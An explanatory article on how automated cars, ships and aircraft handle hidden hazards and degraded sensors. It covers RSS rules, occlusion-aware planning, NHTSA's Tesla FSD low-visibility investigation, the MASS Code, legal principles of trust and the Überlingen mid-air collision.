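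RSS also lets a car assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. If that car is still going fast, there should be nothing stationary close ahead of it. Without this assumption, a car would have to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden just beyond the one in front. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, not counting its response time. Drivers on a busy motorway often follow more closely than that, so they would have to drop back. The assumption fails if the car in front swerves at the last moment, and the following car may then see the obstacle too late to avoid it.

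If everyone complies, there are no collisions, even when views are blocked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction on the distance between two road users. Two road users that are almost touching can see each other. If they are further apart, a third may block the view between them, but each responds properly to the third and the third responds properly to them, so they behave as if they could see each other. The published proof covers only views blocked by another road user. When a wall blocks the view, there is no third road user for both cars to respond to, and safety depends on both keeping to the assumed speeds.

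### When another car does not respond properly

If two cars are side by side on a motorway and the one on the right keeps drifting left, Rule 5 requires the car on the left to do more than avoid moving towards the other.

Its program predicts where the drifting car will go if its acceleration stays the same. It then looks for a combination of braking and steering that avoids a collision and leads back to a safe situation within a set time. If it finds one, that maneuver becomes part of the careful car's proper response, whether or not it is fair that the careful car has to make it.

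The duty begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other car has failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not want a duty to avoid every possible accident, because cars could meet it only by driving extremely slowly all the time. The manoeuvre must also respect the car's duties to everyone else. The car on the left may not swerve into a third car's path, or brake harder than the limit the driver behind relies on. If no manoeuvre meets these conditions, the car owes only its ordinary response and is not responsible for the crash.

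A blocked view makes this duty much less useful. A car can't steer away from a speeding vehicle it hasn't seen, and by the time the vehicle comes into view, the car may have no permitted manoeuvre left. It then has to rely on having approached slowly enough.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS assigns responsibility, because a car that departs from its proper response can end up helping others. For example, a driver who ought to brake might instead accelerate and clear the way for a lorry that is sliding on ice. Under RSS, that driver has broken a rule and would be responsible for any accident that followed between the two vehicles. This seems a fair criticism of RSS as a way of judging accidents, but less so of RSS as a set of instructions, since a program's rule-breaking can't be relied on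 to turn out well.

### Keeping track of what could be hidden

A car that has observed a parked lorry for some time has more information about the space behind it than a car that has just arrived. If nothing has driven in behind the lorry during that time, the hidden space can contain only what was already there. *Set-based prediction* uses this information. The car's software computes every position a hidden road user could have reached, given limits on speed and acceleration, removes those its sensors have shown to be empty, and plans a route that avoids the rest.

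Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much such a memory helps. They took eight recorded traffic scenes and placed imaginary vehicles and pedestrians in the areas the car could not see. They discarded an imaginary road user if every past movement they tried for it would have taken it off the road, through another vehicle, or through space the car had already seen to be empty. Extending the memory from one earlier video frame to 20 reduced the number of possible hidden road users by about 18%.

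This is a modest gain, because more than four-fifths of the possibilities remained, though some of them may not matter. Tan and colleagues also searched for the hidden vehicle that would cause the most trouble even if the car responded as well as it could. In six scenes they found a vehicle that would hit the car if the car kept to its plan, but that the car could avoid by responding. In the other two they found no law-abiding vehicle that would cause a collision. The search tried only a limited number of movements, so it may have missed some.

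Some driving programs have no such memory. SparseDrive, which learned to drive from examples, stops tracking a road user once another vehicle fully hides them. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which SparseDrive then planned a route across the path that the hidden road user went on to take. The paper's own program continued to allow for the hidden road user and left more room. Remembering what has disappeared from view is an obvious precaution here, and it may not require the car to slow down.

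Set-based methods can still produce very cautious driving. According to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), they often overestimate the risk because they don't account for how traffic usually behaves. A car racing out of a quiet driveway counts as much as one moving along a busy road. The paper proposes learning from traffic data how risky each part of the hidden area is.

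Nyberg and colleagues guarantee only that their car won't collide with hidden traffic that obeys the rules. In their crest simulation, they assume that no other vehicle exceeds 20 m/s, so the guarantee doesn't cover a hidden driver going 25 m/s.

### Putting a probability on what is hidden

Another approach is to estimate the probability that somebody is there. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. A program using this model gives each possibility a probability, such as a 10% chance that a pedestrian is standing behind a truck. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

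*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) compared several planners in 60 simulated scenarios at junctions without signals. Two of them, DESPOT and POMCP, sample possible futures. DESPOT avoided a collision in 93.3% of runs and POMCP in about 97.5%, but POMCP needed more computing time than the simpler methods.

Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling handles rare events badly. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck once in every 10,000 passes, a program that samples a few hundred futures will probably not sample one where this happens, and it may then drive as if it never does.

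The result also depends on the program's starting probability that a pedestrian is hidden from view. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested a simulated car with pedestrians it could not see at first. When the program started out certain that nobody was there, the car hit the pedestrian in every run where they appeared suddenly, in 95.8% of runs where they stopped suddenly, and in 39.2% of runs where they hesitated. A starting probability of 20% cut that last rate to 3.3%. Collision rates do not measure how much time the car loses to caution when nobody is there.

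In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the designer set how much risk is tolerable. Their controller estimates the chance of getting through safely from the car's current position and speed, and adjusts the speed when that chance falls below the required level. They tested it in a simulation in which a parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed at random times. The controller typically slowed the car on the approach and accelerated once it had passed a critical point.

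The table compares it with three other controllers over 50 runs in each setting. The worst-case controller brakes whenever it detects a hidden risk, however small. The set-based controller avoids every place a hidden pedestrian could reach. The speed-holding controller ignores hidden pedestrians.

| Controller | Start at 180 m, 2 m/s | Start at 120 m, 6 m/s | Start at 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
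| Probabilistic | 98% safe, 26.9 s | 98% safe, 23.5 s | 100% safe, 11.2 s |
| Worst-case | 100% safe, 55.5 s | 98% safe, 31.4 s | 98% safe, 22.6 s |
| Set-based | 94% safe, 38.3 s | 90% safe, 29.2 s | 82% safe, 27.5 s |
| Speed-holding | 100% safe, 32.7 s | 74% safe, 9.3 s | 90% safe, 14.9 s |

The probabilistic controller was much faster than the worst-case one and about as safe, although with 50 runs a difference of two percentage points is a single collision. The set-based controller did surprisingly badly for a method meant to rule out collisions. Its guarantee depends on how accurately it models the car's motion, and Wang and colleagues explain that this model was slightly inaccurate.

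The test gave the probabilistic controller an advantage, because it calculated its risks from the same pattern of pedestrians that it then met. On a real street nobody knows that pattern exactly. The tolerated risk was also very high, at 5% or 10% for each crossing. The simulated pedestrians stepped out every few seconds, far more often than on most streets, but no regulator would accept a car that hit somebody once in 50 crossings.

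Both approaches can leave some risk of a collision. A set-based planner that assumes a top speed of 20 m/s fully accounts for a hidden car at that speed but ignores one at 21 m/s. A probabilistic planner gives the faster car some weight, but it may accept the risk of hitting it.

### Who picks the numbers?

The choice of limits has large effects. In the first example above, the rear car assumed that the front car would brake at no more than 8 m/s², and it needed a gap of about 40 m. If it assumes a limit of 6 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks to 32 m, which could be 8 m too short if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². With no limit, the rear car has to assume the front car could stop instantly, and the gap grows to about 65 m.

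Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are open about this trade-off between safety and the flow of traffic, and argue that regulators should set the values.

Some regulations already contain such numbers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a collision if the time remaining before impact is above a certain threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models this requirement as a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. With these two figures in the RSS formula and the rest unchanged, the safe gap at 20 m/s falls from 40 m to about 18 m. The regulation does not use the figures to set a following distance, but the comparison shows how much a slightly faster reaction and slightly stronger braking can reduce the safe gap.

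In 2022, IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard on these assumptions. It contains a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave in common driving scenarios (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). The assumptions cover the movement of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, such as how fast they may go or how hard they may brake. An amendment from May 2026 covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026).

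A manufacturer that follows the standard must account for the possibility that cyclists may brake, but it still needs a figure for how hard. A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE states that following this document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Another option is to take the values from real traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a program that predicts how traffic will move and estimates the RSS limits for acceleration and braking from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles. The limits are more realistic as a result and can vary with the road and the weather. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values that matched average human driving produced driving that was not careful enough in bad conditions and slower than necessary in good ones. Copying human drivers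 also means copying how much risk they accept, including risk to people outside the car.

A more basic objection is that whoever picks the numbers decides how much risk is acceptable. Data can show how often drivers brake harder than 6 m/s², but not how many crashes are acceptable in exchange for shorter gaps. If manufacturers decide, they have a reason to prefer values that shorten their passengers' trips, while some of the danger falls on the child behind the parked car.

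The objection is correct, but it applies to every method of driving. A program that learns from examples also accepts some level of risk, but nobody can look up that level. RSS makes it explicit, so a regulator or a court can see it and argue about it. That is an advantage, but it doesn't give the manufacturer the right to choose the level alone.

A common set of values also helps prevent collisions. Suppose one manufacturer programs its cars to assume that hidden traffic passes a certain corner at no more than 15 m/s, but another allows its cars to pass that corner at 20 m/s. Their cars can then collide even though each obeys RSS with its own values.

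## Can a system tell that its own view has become unreliable?

A car can calculate a safe speed from how far it can see only if it measures that distance correctly. A wall at a corner is fairly easy to allow for, because the sensors detect the wall. Fog and glare are harder. A camera pointed at a low sun still produces a picture, and the program that searches the picture for vehicles may wrongly register an empty road. The car then keeps its speed, even if a rule requires it to slow down in poor visibility.

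### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

US regulators suspect that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can fail to recognise when its own view has become unreliable. Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Its *degradation detection system* is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer do this and warn the driver.

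On October 17, 2024, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints article, says that a Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of them and that a report on another alleged an injury. On March 18, 2026, when its count had reached nine crashes, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and raised the number of vehicles under investigation from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

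NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation and set out the findings so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

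A warning just before impact is almost useless. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and its driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking at 4 m/s². The car travels 125 m before braking starts and another 78 m before it stops. The warning therefore has to come about 200 m before a stationary obstacle, but in fog the obstacle may be visible from only 50 m away. The detector has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible.

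In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long FSD takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. It also asked whether the car slows down before handing over control. A car that slows as soon as its view gets worse gives the driver more time, even if the alert comes late.

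Tesla has already changed the detector. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. Tesla identified no effect in the other six. Jalopnik overstated the finding by reporting that the update would have affected three. Even those three crashes might still have happened, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver acts on it.

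Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Even if it works as Tesla claims, it would not solve fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera, so better processing can recover only part of what is missing.

The figure of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The investigation so far is good evidence that the detector can fail in ordinary bad weather, but it can't show how often.

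A correct warning must also reach the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so the alert reaches only a driver who happens to look at the screen. NHTSA asked why, and asked for any tests of the effect on safety. The agency also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to pay extra attention in fog.

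Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, on October 13, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part, so this crash should not be counted with the other nine. But if the driver's account is true, he would not have seen a yellow message on the screen.

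### How a program can detect a bad view

A car can handle some bad conditions without issuing a warning. Wipers clear ordinary rain, headlights help in the dark, and a camera can adjust its exposure to bright light. NHTSA therefore limits its definition of reduced visibility to conditions the car cannot clear and that keep it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead.

One way to detect such conditions is to check the sensor's output directly. If a large part of the picture is pure white, the sun is probably shining into the lens. A patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt. Fog reduces contrast, most of all at a distance, so a program can measure how far ahead it can still make out the lane markings. This measurement is especially useful because the car can use it to calculate how fast to drive.

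These checks need little computation and no second sensor, but each detects only a particular symptom. Thin dust may hide a grey car 80 m ahead while the nearby road stays sharp and the image as a whole looks normal.

A system can also check its view by comparing two sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 100, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 vehicles, they will both miss about one. They will disagree on about 198 others, and each disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong.

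The calculation fails if the same cause affects both sensors, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Two cameras facing the sun may both miss the same car, so their outputs still match. Pairing a camera with radar works better because fog and glare have little effect on radar.

Tesla began to stop using radar in 2021. Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. This is a reasonable concern for steering and braking. If the radar registers a metal sign above the road as an obstacle, the program has to select which sensor to rely on, and a wrong selection can make the car brake unnecessarily.

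A noisy sensor can help a car detect that its perception has degraded, even if the car never steers by that sensor. If the camera and radar normally disagree about one object in 50, and suddenly disagree about one in five, the car has a reason to slow down without knowing which sensor is at fault. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for everything related to it. The title is suggestive, but it does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

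A car that has only cameras can compare what the cameras detect from one moment to the next. A vehicle 40 m ahead can't vanish in a tenth of a second. If it disappears from the software's list of detected objects and nothing has moved in front of it, the camera or the software has probably failed. This check could catch some cases in which FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not those in which it never detected one.

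Designers can also test for unfamiliar inputs. A neural network trained to recognise vehicles is often less reliable on images that differ greatly from its training images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how far a new image lies from the training images and treat a large distance as a warning. Alternatively, designers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement about the new image as a warning.

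This method can catch problems nobody planned for, such as smoke lit by orange street lamps. However, unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A lorry painted in an odd pattern may set off the test on a clear, sunny day. Fog can hide a pedestrian, but it may not set off the test if the training images include plenty of fog.

If designers know which conditions concern them, they can train a detector on labelled examples of those conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it had used to train and test two versions of its detector. A detector trained mostly on glare may recognise glare well but miss dust.

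### Missed warnings and false alarms

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the car responds. A lower threshold catches more bad conditions but produces more false alarms.

False alarms can outnumber correct warnings because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose that in 100,000 minutes of driving, the view is dangerously poor for 100. A detector catches 95 of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. That is 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten warnings are wrong, and many drivers will learn to ignore them. With a higher threshold, the detector might give only 50 false alarms but miss 30 of the 100 bad minutes.

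If the designers can put a cost on each kind of mistake, they can calculate the threshold. The car should respond when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the view is dangerously poor, $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ is the cost of a missed warning. If a missed warning is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should respond whenever $p$ is above about 0.5%. The costs are hard to estimate, partly because every false alarm makes drivers less likely to act on the next correct warning.

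The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. A car that leaves a slightly longer gap for no reason delays its passengers by a second or two, but if it brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. It therefore makes sense to have several thresholds, so that the car leaves a longer gap at the first sign of trouble, then slows down, and alerts the driver only when the evidence is fairly strong.

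NHTSA asked Tesla for its detectors' thresholds and for counts of correct warnings, missed warnings and false alarms. It also asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had made FSD miss more real problems.

Neither the request nor NHTSA's closing summary gives any of these counts, so the best public figure is still Tesla's estimate for the nine crashes. That estimate doesn't show whether Tesla set the threshold too high or whether the detector can't separate good views from bad ones at any threshold. This matters for a possible recall because Tesla could fix a badly chosen threshold with a small software change, but a detector that can't separate the views would need better training data or another sensor.

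### What an autonomous ship should do

Ships run by software also have to recognise when their sensors are failing, and governments have agreed on what should happen then. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which its members adopted in May 2026, covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The organisation invited governments to put the code into effect on July 1, 2026. It is voluntary, but was written so that it could become mandatory later.

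The code sets limits at two levels. Each system on board has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it can work as intended. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, which describes what the ship can and cannot do, including where it can sail, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks people and software each carry out. The envelope also covers foreseeable breakdowns, so a ship can remain within it after one of the systems on board has left its own domain.

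Suppose a ship uses a camera and radar to detect small boats. Fog puts the camera outside its domain, the conditions in which it works as intended. If the envelope allows the ship to continue on radar at a lower speed, the ship is in a *degraded state*. If the radar then fails, the ship can't stay within its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state. If it carries on without doing so, it is in an *unsafe state*, which could directly cause an accident.

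Under Chapter 8, leaving the envelope is the general trigger for a fallback. The chapter on security adds two specific triggers: loss of communication after a security incident, and a security breach at the ship's remote control centre. If the centre is breached, the ship doesn't need a fallback if somebody can take control from another place.

The designers should also plan how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state, and regulators should be able to require tests of the plan. The ship must not endanger people, other ships or the environment while it waits to return to normal. The code allows systems to keep operating at a reduced level, so the ship need not stop. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state. If none is sufficient, the crew or remote operators turn to a contingency plan.

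All of this depends on a provision in Chapter 8 that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its domain. The chapter gives no figure for how quickly or reliably the system must do this. If a camera fails and the software doesn't detect the failure, the ship may be in an unsafe state while every display shows normal operation, and no fallback will begin.

Other provisions reduce this danger. The ship should raise an alert when a critical system is about to leave its domain, so that the crew are warned before it fails. The risk assessment should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. These provisions help with known problems, but a ship still can't raise an alert about a fault that its detectors miss.

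Chapter 16 covers navigation. An autonomous ship must follow the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships, so in fog it has the same duties under Rule 19 as any other ship. Its navigation system should continuously monitor and analyse its surroundings, predict how the situation will develop, and change course or speed early enough to avoid a collision without creating an unacceptable risk of another.

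If the navigation system fails, someone must be able to operate the ship safely by other means. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it replaces. Without that independence, a fault that gives the navigation system wrong information could also disable the override.

The code also requires every ship to have a human master, on board or ashore. Before taking over a function, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. The last-moment warnings that NHTSA found in its review of FSD would not meet this standard. But the code sets no minimum time, and a remote operator who has been watching three other ships may need much longer than an officer on the bridge.

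### Has the UN regulation on automated driving taken effect?

The United Nations has similar rules for cars that drive without human supervision, but their legal status is easy to misunderstand. UN News reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to June 24, 2026.

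The vote did not bring the regulation into force. In a notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) told the countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules that draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would take effect on the day it is adopted, except in countries that have objected or have said that they will not apply it yet.

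The rules leave manufacturers to supply much of the proof that a system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes a report from the forum's March session. The drafters said there that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case*, and monitoring of cars already on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

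When an automated car can no longer drive within its limits, the draft calls for it to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records, in one table, that the drafters proposed this term in May 2026 to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre". The new term describes the state the car should end up in, rather than an action such as pulling over. "Mitigated" also seems more realistic than "minimal", because a car that has lost its view in fog may be unable to find the safest place to stop.

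As with the ship code, the fallback can't help if the car doesn't detect that it has left its limits. A manufacturer's safety case should include how often its detector misses fog, glare and dust, how often it gives false alarms, and how early it warns. Monitoring can then show whether those figures match performance on real roads, but only if the manufacturer can find the relevant crashes in its own data. Tesla told NHTSA it could not do this consistently.

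Regulators and manufacturers held a first workshop on October 15, 2026, to compare interpretations of the rules and propose amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It would be useful for them to agree on a common way to measure missed warnings, because otherwise two manufacturers could report the same miss rate after testing in very different fog.

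## Must a careful agent make up for a faulty one?

Two cars are driving towards each other in fog, on a lane too narrow for them to pass. Each driver can see 30 m. If each car can stop in 15 m, they stop just before they touch. If one car needs all 30 m to stop, they avoid a collision only if the other is already standing still.

A careful driver can make up for a careless one, but only up to a point. The two stopping distances must total no more than 30 m, so if one car needs more distance, the other must stop in less. The table shows this trade-off for cars that respond in 0.5 seconds and brake at 4 m/s².

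| Careless car's speed | Its stopping distance | Room left for the careful car | Careful car's highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 km/h | 15 m | 15 m | 33 km/h |
| 39 km/h | 20 m | 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 44 km/h | 25 m | 5 m | 17 km/h |
| 49 km/h | 30 m | 0 m | standing still |
| 58 km/h | 40 m | none | none |

In the last row, the careless car hits even a stationary car at about 32 km/h, so the careful driver can't prevent the collision by slowing down.

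Slowing down does make the crash less severe. If both cars are travelling at 49 km/h when the drivers see each other, and both brake, they collide with a closing speed of about 79 km/h. If one of them is travelling at 33 km/h instead, the closing speed is about 53 km/h and the crash releases less than half as much energy.

The careful driver also doesn't know which row of the table applies. By the time the other car is in view, it is too late to choose a lower approach speed, so the driver has to assume something about the other car in advance. Germany's road code, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), includes the assured-clear-distance rule, but where a road is so narrow that drivers could endanger oncoming vehicles, it requires them to be able to stop within half the distance they can see. Each driver may then assume that the other will need no more than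 the remaining half to stop.

### When may a driver trust other people?

Courts in several countries let road users assume that others will obey the law, until something suggests that they won't. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025) gives everyone a right to expect reasonable care from others, unless they know or should know that they won't get it. The "should know" condition prevents drivers from benefiting from their own inattention. A decision cited with the instruction also denies this right to anyone who isn't taking ordinary care themselves, so a speeding driver has no right to expect others to be careful.

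Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), even a person with the right of way must use reasonable care to avoid an accident.

German law has a similar *principle of trust*. Road users who obey the rules may expect others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless the visible situation gives reason to think otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to decide how far this principle goes in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023). A man had run across the road on a bridge in Berlin at about 11 p.m. without stopping, and a car hit him after he crossed the centre line. He accepted half the blame and sued for half his losses.

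The lower court dismissed his claim, holding that the driver could trust him to stop at the centre line and had to react only once he crossed it, when it was too late to avoid him. The BGH disagreed, holding that drivers must watch the whole width of the road. They may trust an adult at the kerb not to step out just in front of them, and a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle not to start walking again unexpectedly. But this man was still running, and nothing indicated that he had seen the car.

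The difference is about two seconds. The road was 12.5 m wide, and an expert thought the man had probably been running at 12 to 18 km/h. At 12 km/h he would have needed 1.9 seconds to reach the middle. A car at 50 km/h covers 26 m in that time, which may be enough to turn a collision into a near miss.

The BGH sent the case back without finding the driver at fault, partly because the lower court had left open whether an oncoming van had hidden the runner. If the van had hidden the runner, the driver would have had no sign to react to.

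### What ends the trust

In the Berlin case, the sign was the way the man moved, but sometimes the kind of person is enough. The German code requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake for children, older people and people who need help, so as not to endanger them at all.

The setting can matter too, even if nobody is in view. BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Autofahrerin nach Verkehrsunfall im Zusammenhang mit Kollision mit Müllcontainer* (2023) deals with drivers passing a refuse lorry when a worker may suddenly step out from behind it. A driver who can't leave enough room at the side has to go slowly enough to stop at once. This is stricter than RSS, which assumes that hidden road users will emerge carefully. A refuse lorry at work is good evidence that somebody is behind it and concentrating on the bins.

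Austria's Supreme Court held that road users must treat a doubtful traffic situation as a dangerous one (OGH, 1962). Drivers can also remove doubt by communicating. Under the German traffic code, a driver may rely on someone else giving up priority only after the two have reached an understanding.

The same limits apply to the person who has priority. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, reports a case about a pedestrian on a protected crossing. The pedestrian had to at least glance at the traffic and wait if a car was already dangerously close, but could otherwise expect drivers to stop.

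A program needs a more exact definition of "reason to doubt". Suppose an automated car has priority at a junction and detects another car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h. When the other car is 40 m from the line, it can still stop by braking gently, at 2.4 m/s². At 20 m it needs 4.8 m/s², and at 12 m it needs 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. The program could start slowing the automated car when the braking the other car needs exceeds what drivers normally use at that junction. Waiting until the other car physically cannot stop would mean trusting its driver for as long as possible, but it would leave the automated car very little time to respond.

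In poor visibility, signs arrive late or not at all, so a driver who slows down only after noticing one will often be too late. The duty to drive at a speed that suits the view does not depend on such signs. OGH (1971) states that the principle of trust does not release anyone from rules that apply regardless of what others do. A driver in fog may trust oncoming traffic to keep to its half of the view, but must still keep to the other half.

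### What the careful driver owes once the trust has ended

Ordinary care may require a driver who has reason to expect a collision to swerve as well as brake. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites California's rule that the driver must do so if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid the crash. The paper proposes allowing an automated car to break a traffic rule, such as a speed limit, if a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, and following the rule would lead to greater harm.

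As in RSS, the car must not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. A blocked view can therefore rule out an escape even when the danger is visible, because it may hide what is in the lane the car would move into. D'Amato and colleagues point out that swerving into a hidden area may count as negligence, because the harm the car would cause there is unpredictable. So drivers who want to make up for other people's mistakes have to keep some space in view beside them as well as in front.

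### How two aircraft receive opposite instructions

A driver who brakes for a careless one rarely makes things worse, but a pilot who tries to help can cause a collision. Two aircraft at the same height will miss each other if one climbs while the other descends, but they may collide if both crews decide to descend.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) solves this by coordinating the two aircraft. Each aircraft's unit measures the distance to other aircraft and how fast it is shrinking, then divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time until they are closest. For two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, the estimate is 40 seconds.

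A US Federal Aviation Administration booklet, hosted by the aviation safety website SKYbrary, lists the warning times between 20,000 and 42,000 feet. A *traffic advisory*, which alerts the crew to the other aircraft, gives 48 seconds' warning, and a *resolution advisory*, which instructs the crew to climb or descend, gives 35 seconds. Earlier warnings would cause more unnecessary alerts. The unit also checks the difference in height, so an aircraft passing far overhead does not set off an alert.

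If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages before issuing instructions. When one unit selects a descent, it sends a message that prevents the other from also selecting one. If both units make the same choice at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their identification codes determines which one changes its choice. The crews don't have to talk to each other or know which of them is at fault.

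Each crew must follow its own instruction because that instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. Rule 17 lets the crew of a stand-on ship judge when the other ship has failed to act, but pilots with 35 seconds left have little time to make that judgment.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, and visibility at that height was at least 10 km. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

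- **50 seconds before the collision:** both crews received a traffic advisory.
- **43 seconds:** the air traffic controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS instructed the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb. At that moment the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down.
- **33 seconds:** the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
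- **29 seconds:** the controller repeated his instruction to descend. He then warned of traffic to the Tupolev's right, although the Boeing was on its left.
- **22 seconds:** TCAS instructed the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they did.
- **13 seconds:** the Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent to the controller.
- **8 seconds:** TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster. They continued to descend.

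The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev.

The Boeing crew followed their instruction throughout. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the investigators criticised almost everyone else. But both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had flown the same path, they would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

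The Boeing crew could not reasonably have been expected to make up for the Tupolev crew's mistake, because they had no good way to know about it. The controller's instruction to descend was addressed to the Tupolev, and it was dark. Even if they had noticed the Tupolev descending, they could not have known whether its crew would correct the mistake a moment later. If the Boeing crew had switched to a climb just as the Tupolev crew corrected their mistake and began to climb, both aircraft would have been climbing.

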